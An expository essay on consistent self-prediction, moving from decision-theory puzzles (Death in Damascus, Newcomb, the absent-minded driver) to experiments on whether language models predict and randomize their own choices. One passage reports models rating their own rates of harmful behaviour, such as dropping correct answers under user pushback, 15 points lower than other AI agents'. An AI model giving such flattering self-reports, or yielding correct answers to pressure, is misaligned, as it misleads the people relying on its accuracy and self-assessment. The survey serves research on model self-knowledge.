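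Arntzenius tentatively rejects this reading. People seldom have a device that can carry out an act with a chosen probability, and someone who had one would face a different problem, with a separate option for each probability the device could be set to. Arntzenius suggests that making a mixed decision is just having certain credences at the end of rational deliberation. He admits the odd result that decision theory then evaluates beliefs about acts and never the acts themselves. Wolfgang Schwarz contrasts this view with one on which indecision is a special state of intention that some chance-like process resolves. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these problems the appeal to mixed decisions rests on a wrong calculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

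Joyce and Armendt say that the man may break the tie however he likes. Armendt offers "just pick" as a rule of thumb that spares anyone who recognizes the problem from calculating the equilibrium.

Whether the man's self-prediction is true depends on which of these readings we choose. If he always breaks ties by staying at home, his credence of 0.4 in going to Aleppo is false. If he also knows his habit, his credence drops to 0, which makes Aleppo worth 0.8 and Damascus nothing, so the two are no longer tied. They aren't tied if he expects to toss a fair coin either, since Damascus is then worth 0.5 and Aleppo 0.3. His belief is both stable and true only if his way of picking sends him to Aleppo 40% of the time.

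An equilibrium of belief is therefore weaker than a fixed point of the response function f. It guarantees that his preferences give him no reason to depart from the prediction, as Kakutani's theorem did for the goalkeeper. Something else has to make the prediction come true, and the mixed act does so by construction.

### Foreseeing the act or only its probability

Randomizing protects the man only if Death can't foresee how the coin will land. If Death foresees the act itself, the man dies whatever probability p of going to Aleppo he chooses. The plan is then worth −0.2p, so he does best to set p = 0 and avoid the journey.

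Causal decision theory nevertheless values each city at 0.4 at the equilibrium. It holds the probabilities of the two entries fixed while comparing the cities, so it counts a chance of survival that the man knows he won't get. Evidential decision theory, its main rival, values an option by how well the agent should expect to do after learning that they have chosen it. This makes Damascus worth 0 and Aleppo −0.2, so he should stay in Damascus.

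Now suppose a merchant sells tosses of a coin that even Death can't predict. A man who lets the coin choose survives half the time and pays 0.1 for travel on average, so the toss is worth 0.4. Damascus is worth a and Aleppo is worth 0.8 − a, so at least one of them is always worth 0.4 or more. A follower of causal decision theory therefore never pays any fee for the toss, although half of those who buy it survive and everyone who doesn't buy it dies. The theory's defenders can reply that one of the cities is already safe and that the coin is no better than a guess at finding it. That is true, but the reply is hard to accept when everyone who guesses dies.

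The situation changes if Death foresees only the probability. Suppose Death learns p and then independently goes to Aleppo with the same probability. The man survives if they go to different cities, so his plan is worth

2p(1 − p) − 0.2p = 1.8p − 2p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 0.45, where it is 0.405, compared with 0.400 at the equilibrium of p = 0.4. If he could commit to a probability before Death made the prediction, he would choose 0.45. But once Death has made the prediction, a man who expects Death to be in Aleppo with probability 0.45 does better to stay, so only 0.4 is consistent. The equilibrium differs from the best commitment in the same way that performatively stable predictions differ from performatively optimal ones.

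### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, predicting oneself makes no difference to the causal choice. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a box that contains $1. A highly reliable predictor has put $10 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. (These are Arntzenius's amounts, and most versions use larger ones.)

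Suppose the predictor is perfect, and let b be the agent's credence that it will take both boxes. Under causal decision theory, the opaque box alone is worth 10(1 − b) dollars, and both boxes are worth 10(1 − b) + 1. At b = 0.2 the values are $8 and $9, and at b = 1 they are $0 and $1. Both values fall as b rises, but taking both boxes is always worth a dollar more, so deliberation raises b until the agent is certain, correctly, that it will take both and that the opaque box is empty.

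Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, which is worth $10, compared with $1 for taking both. An evidential agent can also be certain of its choice and right about it. So both theories allow a stable self-prediction here, and they differ on which choice is rational.

Some philosophers object to the causal theory because agents who take one box end up richer. Arntzenius answers with a case where the evidential theory loses money. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, of which the Yankees win 90%. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. Whichever she is told, the Red Sox bet has the better payoff, so if she follows the evidential theory, she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game.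 She would do better to ignore the predictor's announcements, even though they are all true.

Simon Huttegger developed a version of deliberative decision theory in which evidential and causal decision theory give the same recommendation in Newcomb problems. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends it to unstable problems.

### The absent-minded driver

A self-prediction can matter even if nobody else predicts the agent. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published an example in 1997, and Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry responded the same year. In the example, a driver passes up to two junctions on his way home. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions look alike, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

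Because he can't tell the junctions apart, he has to use the same probability p of continuing at both. Before setting out, he values such a plan at

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best plan is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Without randomizing, the most he can get is 1, by always continuing.

The puzzle starts when he reaches a junction. Suppose he had planned always to continue. He then thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so leaving now is worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets from his plan. A good plan seems to have become a bad one merely because he is carrying it out, since he has learned nothing he didn't expect.

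Aumann, Hart and Perry's answer is that the driver controls only the junction where he is. What he does at the other one is something he has to predict. Let q be his predicted probability of continuing there. He always reaches the first junction but reaches the second only with probability q, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/(1 + q). At the first junction, continuing is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q and leaving is worth 0. At the second, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 4. On average, the advantage of continuing is

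[(4 − 3q) − 3q]/(1 + q) = (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

This is positive if q is below 2/3 and negative if q is above it. So a driver who expects to leave at the other junction should continue at this one, and a driver who is sure he would continue there should leave here. He faces both junctions in the same state of mind, so his prediction for the other has to match what he does at this one, which is possible only if q = 2/3. He then thinks there is a 60% chance that he is at the first junction, and continuing and leaving have the same expected payoff, 1.6.

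The driver's consistent prediction agrees with the best plan, and his other self wants the same thing he does. In Damascus, Death wants the opposite of what the man wants, and a man facing a Death who knew only p would have liked to commit to a probability other than the one he consistently predicts.

As in Death in Damascus, though, the driver has no preference between continuing and exiting when he predicts that he will continue with probability 2/3, so something other than preference must make him continue two times in three. If he has no randomizer, or habit that works like one, the prediction is false.

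With other payoffs, a driver's prediction and plan can agree and he can still end up with the worse outcome. Suppose leaving at the first junction is worth 1, leaving at the second 0, and passing both 4. The advantage of continuing is now (8q − 1)/(1 + q), so the consistent predictions are 0, 1/8 and 1. A driver who expects to leave will leave and get 1, while one who expects to continue will continue and get 4. Both predict themselves correctly and choose well given their predictions. Under FixDT, the driver should adopt the belief that he will continue, but deliberation that starts from a credence in continuing below 1/8 leads him to leave at the first junction.

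### The objection that a deliberating agent has no such probabilities

All these calculations give an agent a credence in its own act while it is still choosing. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that it should have one, and Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent isn't certain which option it will choose, from a strong thesis, that it has no probabilities for its options. The weak thesis allows a credence of 0.4 in going to Aleppo, but the strong thesis doesn't.

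Spohn's first argument assumes that someone's credence can be measured by the odds at which they will bet. Suppose an agent prefers B to A by 4 units of utility and is offered a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15. The net gain is 5, so the agent can profitably take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but a net gain of only 2, so the agent refuses it and does B. The agent's willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so it has no betting odds for A, and hence no credence in A.

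Rabinowicz replies that the agent would take the first bet only if it were sure enough that it would then do A, which is a prediction about itself. He accepts a repaired version of the argument, in which offering a bet changes how likely the agent is to do A. But he concludes only that betting odds are a bad measure of that probability, not that the probability doesn't exist. Rewarding accuracy caused the same problem for scoring rules, and nobody concluded from it that the agent had no output distribution.

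Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that might avoid the trouble. The agent agrees to take either side of a bet on A, and the other party later decides which. If the bet costs C and pays S, and the agent's probability for A is P, buying is worth PS − C and selling is worth C − PS. A cautious agent with no idea which side it will get accepts only if neither value is negative, which requires P = C/S. The agreement gives it no motive to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz concedes that people rarely know so little about what the other party will choose, so the method has little practical use.

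Levi's betting argument concerns an agent that prefers a to b and is offered a bet that pays S if it chooses a. The agent can accept the bet and then choose a, so it loses nothing by paying any price up to S. Its betting rate for a is therefore 1. If that rate is its credence, it is certain of choosing a, and by the weak thesis b is no longer a real option. The only available options would then be the best ones, so rational choice would never rule anything out.

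Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may want to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent unsure whether it will choose option a shouldn't pay the full stake for a bet on it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answers that an agent who controls both the bet and the act cannot have such doubts while deliberating about the act, because having them means treating the act as something that will happen to it.

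Levi's result is less damaging to deliberational equilibrium than it looks, because it requires options worse than the best to have probability zero, and they do at an equilibrium. When two options tie for best, Levi argues that the agent should be certain of choosing one or the other, but his argument fixes no probability for either. In the Damascus case, the two cities tie at a credence of 0.4, and the argument gives no reason to think this number right or wrong.

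Spohn's second argument is that probabilities of acts are useless, because an agent chooses the act it likes best however probable that act is. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can use them to give less thought to options it is unlikely to choose, and that they help explain why deliberation swings back and forth in cases like Death in Damascus. The second point seems decisive against the claim that they are always useless. The man in Death in Damascus needs to know where Death is likely to be, and his best evidence is what he himself is likely to do.

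Levi can still reject the example. If an agent has no probability for its act, it also has none for anything the act is evidence about, such as the entry in Death's book. Levi draws this conclusion for Newcomb's problem and denies that it is a proper decision problem in which the two theories conflict. A formula of Rabinowicz's shows how easily a problem's description can imply the act probabilities that Levi forbids, even without stating them. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of the people who make each choice, and 90% of its predictions of each choice are right. These figures are consistent only if each choice has probability 1/2.

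Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the strong thesis and warns that gaps in an agent's credences would undermine much of probability theory. In one of his examples, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that she will worry would have to equal his credence that he will go to Iraq, so under the strong thesis he can have neither. Hájek also finds it strange that onlookers may assign probabilities to a person's choice while the person, who has better evidence, may not.

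### The defence from transparency

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the thesis without relying on bets. To answer the objection that it leaves gaps in an agent's credences, they describe a detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it and is now thinking through new evidence. She has dropped her old credence and hasn't yet settled on a new one, but nobody finds this gap alarming. If deliberation is also a way of updating, an agent that is still deliberating may lack a credence about its act for the same reason.

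Liu and Price's main argument concerns what philosophers call transparency. People who want to know whether they believe it is raining normally look at the weather, not at their own minds. Following Richard Moran, Liu and Price think that choices work the same way. A guest who is asked at breakfast "Will you have toast?" considers whether to have toast. If the landlady then asks whether he expects to order it, he can only go back to the first question. He could study his past orders as he would a stranger's, but he would then have stopped deciding. On this account, agents who are deliberating cannot predict their choice from evidence about themselves instead of reasons for acting, but they can still know what they will do by making up their minds.

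In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that much of the remaining dispute is about words. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent has beliefs about its own decision, but that these beliefs make themselves true, as in the Leap case, so the agent may disregard its earlier evidence about what it will do. Levi would call the same states intentions. Joyce and Levi both accept that past behaviour doesn't bind the agent while it is choosing.

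In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova takes a middle position. Suppose one person has kept 30% of her exercise resolutions and is thinking of training for a marathon, while another has a 30% chance of getting a place in a marathon by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first person would be wrong to treat her perseverance as a lottery, because it is up to her. She can still use the figure, for instance to arrange help for the weeks when she is likely to give up. This seems the most useful view for self-prediction in practice, since it allows a person to use her record in planning without letting it determine her choice.

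### Fixed points if the objection holds

The strong thesis, if true, rules out one way of reaching a consistent self-prediction. The man in Damascus couldn't move his credence towards 0.4, because he would have no credence about his own choice while he deliberates. Arntzenius's reading of the equilibrium would also fail, because it takes the equilibrium to consist only of that credence.

Harper's mixed act is easier to reconcile with the thesis. A man with a randomizer deliberates about how to set it, but once he has set it, the result of the draw isn't up to him. Liu and Price imagine a creature that has a coin inside it and moves left on heads and right on tails. They see no obstacle to its having a credence of 50% in each direction while the coin is in the air. They contrast it with a creature that chooses by unplugging its whole processor and tossing that, and so can't think about the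 odds during the toss. Even if the thesis is right, then, an agent that chooses at random can predict itself if it has settled the odds and can still think during the draw.

Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis concerns only unconditional probabilities, so the man can also find the right setting without violating it. He can suppose that he sets the device to p, infer that Death is in Aleppo with probability p, and ask whether he would then rather do something else. The only setting at which he would not is 0.4.

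The response function f is unaffected for the same reason, since f(p) is conditional on the report p. An observer can measure f and solve f(p) = p whatever the agent believes. The agent can also report the solution before it starts to deliberate, or about a choice it will make later, which Levi allows. It is harder to say what the absent-minded driver may predict. He is at the other junction at a different time, so a prediction about it seems permissible, but any credence about what he does there is also evidence about what he is doing at this one. If the strong thesis forbids that credence too, he can still find 2/3 by supposing each plan in turn, but he can't believe that he will follow the 2/3 plan until he has stopped choosing.

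## What experiments show about language models

Researchers usually test whether a language model can predict itself by asking for the prediction in one conversation and observing the choice in another, so the prediction can't affect the choice. These tests measure how accurately a model predicts its own habits. A few other experiments keep a stated probability in the model's context while it chooses, which comes closer to measuring the response function f.

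### Predictions about another conversation

Much of this work follows a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues. They finetuned language models (trained them further) to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even though the other models had been finetuned on that same behaviour. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to facts about itself.

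Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, interprets such results more narrowly. On this reading, a model has an advantage over outsiders because it predicts itself with the same learned concepts that it uses to respond, but it needn't be observing anything that happens inside it. Lindsey calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for reports that depend on the internal state they describe. Siyuan Song and two colleagues had raised the related objection that models predict similar models well, and a model is most similar to itself. Once they accounted for similarity, they found no further advantage.

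This dispute matters less for consistent self-prediction than for theories of introspection, because a report can be consistent no matter how the model arrived at it.

### Forecasting the result of reasoning

Naphade and colleagues, who asked models to predict the fifth word of a reply, also asked them to predict probabilities. They generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and kept the 196 on which three language models disagreed strongly. They then collected three answers to each dilemma in separate conversations:

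- For the reasoned answer, the model thought step by step and then stated its probabilities of taking each action. The researchers averaged ten such runs.
- For the forecast, the model predicted, without reasoning first, what probabilities it would state after reasoning.
- For the immediate answer, the model stated its probabilities without reasoning and without any mention of a future self.

They measured the distance between answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reasoned answer gives action A probability r and another answer gives it q, the divergence is

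r log(r/q) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is the expected extra loss, under the logarithmic scoring rule, from reporting q when the true probability is r. For example, if r is the reasoned answer of 80%, the divergence is 0.026 for a forecast of 70% and 0.193 for an immediate answer of 50%.

GPT 5.2's forecasts were on average much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its later decisions before it reasons its way to them. But their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, is consistent with another explanation. The forecasting prompt made one of the model's later layers spread attention more widely over the text. When they copied that attention pattern into a run with the ordinary prompt, it produced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They suggest that wider attention leads to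 a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the forecasting prompt may work partly by encouraging that analysis, which a model could do without knowing anything about itself.

Comparing a model's predictions of itself with other models' predictions of it is a better test of self-knowledge. Across the four tasks in Introspect-Bench, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). That result pools all four tasks, so it doesn't establish an advantage on the dilemmas alone.

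The dilemma task also compares a model's forecast with the probability it states after reasoning. If a model forecasts 70% and states 70% after every round of reasoning, its forecast would count as perfect even if it always took action A.

### Whether the predictions are about the model itself

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' self-predictions with their behaviour and found a much weaker result. The study used nine evaluations and twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, in each of many school and university subjects. A good self-prediction would identify the subjects in which the model does this most often.

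Models that saw only a description of the situation did barely better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.04 between predicted and measured rates. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the correlation was higher when the same models answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and when the prediction was the average of what other models predicted about themselves (0.35). The correlation between each model's predictions and its own behaviour was only 0.02 higher than the correlation between its predictions and other models' behaviour.

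Asking about the model itself had one clear effect. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

Introspect-Bench tests how well a model predicts its response to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar test how well it reports its rates across many prompts. They also found that the first ability can improve with little change in the second. After training in the style of Binder and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its responses to single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its reports about its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The ability to predict responses to single prompts is more relevant here, because a consistent self-prediction concerns one context. But a consistent self-prediction requires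 the probability of each option, which is harder than naming the most likely response.

### Training that moves its own target

A model's prediction can affect its choice in another conversation if training links the two. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own tendency to agree and found that the training changed that tendency. They call this a fixed-point problem, because the record goes out of date as the model learns it.

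| Model | Change in behaviour | Correlation of predictions with new behaviour | Correlation with old behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The two correlations nearly agree for the models whose behaviour changed least. Qwen's predictions described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions described its new behaviour better, so they seem to have changed along with its behaviour.

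This loop runs through the model's weights, so deleting the report from the context doesn't remove the loop. A model is at a fixed point if training it on a record of its own behaviour leaves that behaviour unchanged. Blandfort and Pawar report one round of training, after which Gemma was already close to a fixed point. Further rounds would be a form of the repeated retraining studied in performative prediction.

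Training a model to give particular answers can also improve its predictions of what it will say. Naphade and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions with randomly assigned words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although its training never included that question.

### Whether a model can tell its own temperature

A language model's output distribution depends partly on its sampling temperature, which the user or developer sets and the model can't read. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models to estimate whether their temperature was high or low. In one exchange at a low temperature, the model answered correctly and cited the consistency of its recent responses. Given the same prompt at a high temperature, it wrote eccentric prose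 and did not answer correctly. In a later version of the test, the model first wrote a sentence about elephants so that it had some text to judge.

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's correct reports of its temperature as a minimal kind of introspection. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. These reports qualify because temperature affects the text, which in turn affects the report.

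Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this definition is too broad. Someone who reads a thermometer can correctly say that they have a fever, but that isn't introspection. For introspection, they require a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models, run at temperatures from 0 to 2, wrote a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or one of no specified kind, then judged their own temperature from it. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models did no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing.

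The result matters for self-prediction because temperature can change the consistent report substantially. Suppose the invented example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, with its consistent report of 0.4, holds at a temperature of 1 for a choice between two single tokens. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds of A against B. After a report of 0.1, the original probability of A is 0.25, so the odds are 1 to 3. Squaring them gives 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.1, so the consistent report is now 0.1. The old report of 0.4 would lead to a probability of only 0.31. A model that can't detect which temperature applies can't determine which report to give unless someone supplies the temperature.

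### Choosing with a stated probability

Language models can often state the right probabilities for a random process but can't produce outcomes that match them. In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked models to simulate whether a user would like each of a series of posts. The share of likes the models reported didn't match the share in the sequences they wrote. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) measured token probabilities directly. When asked to flip a fair coin, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model each gave "heads" a probability above 99%.

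Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. The prompt offered two letters and told the model to choose one with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. Foster tested six models at nine values of π, from 1% to 99%. Three models had open weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Twelve versions of the prompt varied the letters and their order. In the main experiment, each open-weight model made 480 choices at each value of π and each commercial model made 120, always in a fresh conversation.

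Without a randomizer, the models that reasoned first almost always picked the more likely letter. At every π other than 1/2, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen did so every time, Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 choices, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840. At π = 1/2, the models picked the letter named in the instruction between 51% and 90% of the time. Gemini's 51% was the average of 35% when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when it listed it second.

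Results varied more across models when they answered immediately. Gemma still always picked the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. Qwen mixed its choices more, and its average error was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 18.4 when it reasoned. Nemotron favoured the letter named in the instruction at every value of π, picking it 56% of the time even when the instruction gave it a probability of 1%. This fits the hypothesis that a word already in the context becomes more likely to appear again, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

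In another version, each model made ten choices in a row and saw a record of its earlier ones. At π = 1/2, five of the six models picked the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time. They did this mostly by alternating, switching letters after 80% to 99% of choices. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. The overall frequency was right, but anyone who had seen the record could have predicted most of the choices. In each context, the models still assigned nearly all the probability to one letter.

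At π = 1/3, Gemma and Qwen picked the named letter a nearly fixed number of times per sequence. Gemma picked it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, while independent draws would produce that count in about 12. The other four models still picked the more likely letter nearly every time.

Access to a randomizer fixed most of this. Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. They used it for almost every choice, usually picking the named letter if the number was below π. The table shows the percentage of choices in which the models picked the named letter when they reasoned first.

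| π | Haiku, no tool | Haiku, tool | Qwen, no tool | Qwen, tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 25% | 0 | 27.5 | 0 | 23.3 |
| 33.3% | 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 37.3 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 50.4 |
| 66.7% | 100 | 65.0 | 100 | 66.2 |
| 75% | 100 | 73.3 | 100 | 74.0 |
| 90% | 100 | 93.3 | 100 | 93.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.3 |

With the tool, the average error was between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points for all six models. A perfect randomizer would show errors of about 1.3 points with 480 choices and 2.5 with 120, so chance can explain nearly all of the remaining error.

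The randomizer helped less when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. Foster also had them play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Some prizes were larger, but the matching player should still have picked each option half the time. When one of the matching player's prizes was four or eight times the base amount, Gemma used the randomizer for only 7% of its choices. As the matching player, it almost always chose the option with the large prize.

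### Reading the results as a response function

If a model treated a probability in its own report as these models treated the probability in Foster's instruction, the table would be a rough graph of f. This is an inference, because π was an instruction from the experimenter, not the model's forecast.

Without the tool, the graph of f is a step that rises near 1/2, whereas the threshold agent's step falls. Reports near 0 lead to a frequency of 0 and reports near 1 lead to a frequency of 1, so there are fixed points at or very near both ends. Both are attracting because f is flat there. For example, if the model reported 67% and then corrected its report to match what it did, it would next report 100% and be right.

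There may be a third fixed point in the middle. Haiku's frequency is 0% at a stated probability of one third and 62.5% at one half. If f is continuous, it has a repelling fixed point somewhere between them. But because f rises so steeply there, even the best whole-percentage prediction near that point could be far from accurate. For Gemini, the position of this point would depend on which letter the prompt lists first.

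Nemotron's immediate answers give a different graph. The model chooses the named letter more than half the time at every π, so no report below 50% can be consistent. At π = 50% it chooses that letter 81% of the time, so if f is continuous, at least one report above 50% is consistent.

With the randomizer, f(p) is close to p for every p, as in the case of Bob and the chasm. Almost any report would come true, because the model would use the report as its threshold. If the model had fixed its threshold before anyone asked for a report, only one report would be consistent.

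A model might respond differently to its own forecast than to an instruction, because a forecast only describes what it is likely to do. It might treat "I will pick A with probability 70%" as a promise or as a guess that it can ignore. Foster's letters also gave the model no reason to prefer either option. In a choice between two holidays or two arguments, its ordinary preference might outweigh the stated probability, which would make f flatter.

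### Measuring the response to a self-report

To test this directly, an experimenter could ask a model how likely it is to pick A, insert an answer such as "30%" as though the model had given it, and then ask for the choice. Repeating this many times for each of a range of reports from 0% to 100% would give an estimate of f, the probability of picking A as a function of the reported probability. The consistent reports are those where the graph of f meets the diagonal. The experimenter could also let the model answer freely, to see whether its own report is close to a consistent one.

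If the model answers immediately with a single token, its token probabilities give f(p) without any sampling. If the model reasons first, f(p) is harder to measure because it is an average over everything the model might write between the report and the choice. In the replies that Foster read in full from his matching-pennies game, the models often computed the right mixture and then argued for one option. In one reply, Gemma wrote "But since I have to pick one" before choosing. The final token may be almost certain in every conversation even if different conversations reach different choices, so the experimenter has to sample many complete replies.

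Testing eleven reports in steps of ten percentage points, with 480 choices after each, takes a moderate number of replies (5,280). If f is roughly a straight line, this gives its slope to within about 0.04 and, if the slope is about 1/2, the consistent report to within about three percentage points. When the slope is close to 1, as with the randomizer, a tiny error in estimating f can greatly shift the estimate of the consistent report, so no realistic number of replies would show exactly which reports are consistent.

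The test would need several controls. Deleting the prediction before the model chooses would separate the effect of being asked for a prediction from the effect of seeing it. Attributing the same prediction to another person would show whether it matters that the prediction is the model's own. The experimenter should also swap the order of the options and compare "70% for A" with "30% for B", since the choice may depend on which option the prediction names.

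A model may also notice when an answer was written for it. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude models' responses and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually called the word an accident, but some accepted it as intended when Lindsey also inserted the matching concept into their earlier internal activity. A model might therefore give less weight to a report it didn't produce. Researchers can check this by sampling many reports from the model and comparing how often it makes each choice after writing "40%" itself and after an inserted "40%". If the frequencies differ, the inserted reports don't give the right f for the model's own forecasts.

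No published study appears to have run this test. Blandfort and Pawar state that their method assumes, among other conditions, that asking about behaviour doesn't influence it, and they note that survey researchers know of a "mere-measurement effect", in which asking people about their behaviour changes it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studies how a model's confidence affects what it does, but it has the model estimate how likely an earlier answer is to be correct rather than forecast a choice.

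*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which models were trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The training substantially improved their predictions, including on a type of test it hadn't covered, in which the experimenter plants a hint in the prompt. Changing a self-report from 40% to 60% is also an edit to the context, so a model that could predict the effect of that change would have an estimate of f and could look for a consistent report before giving one.
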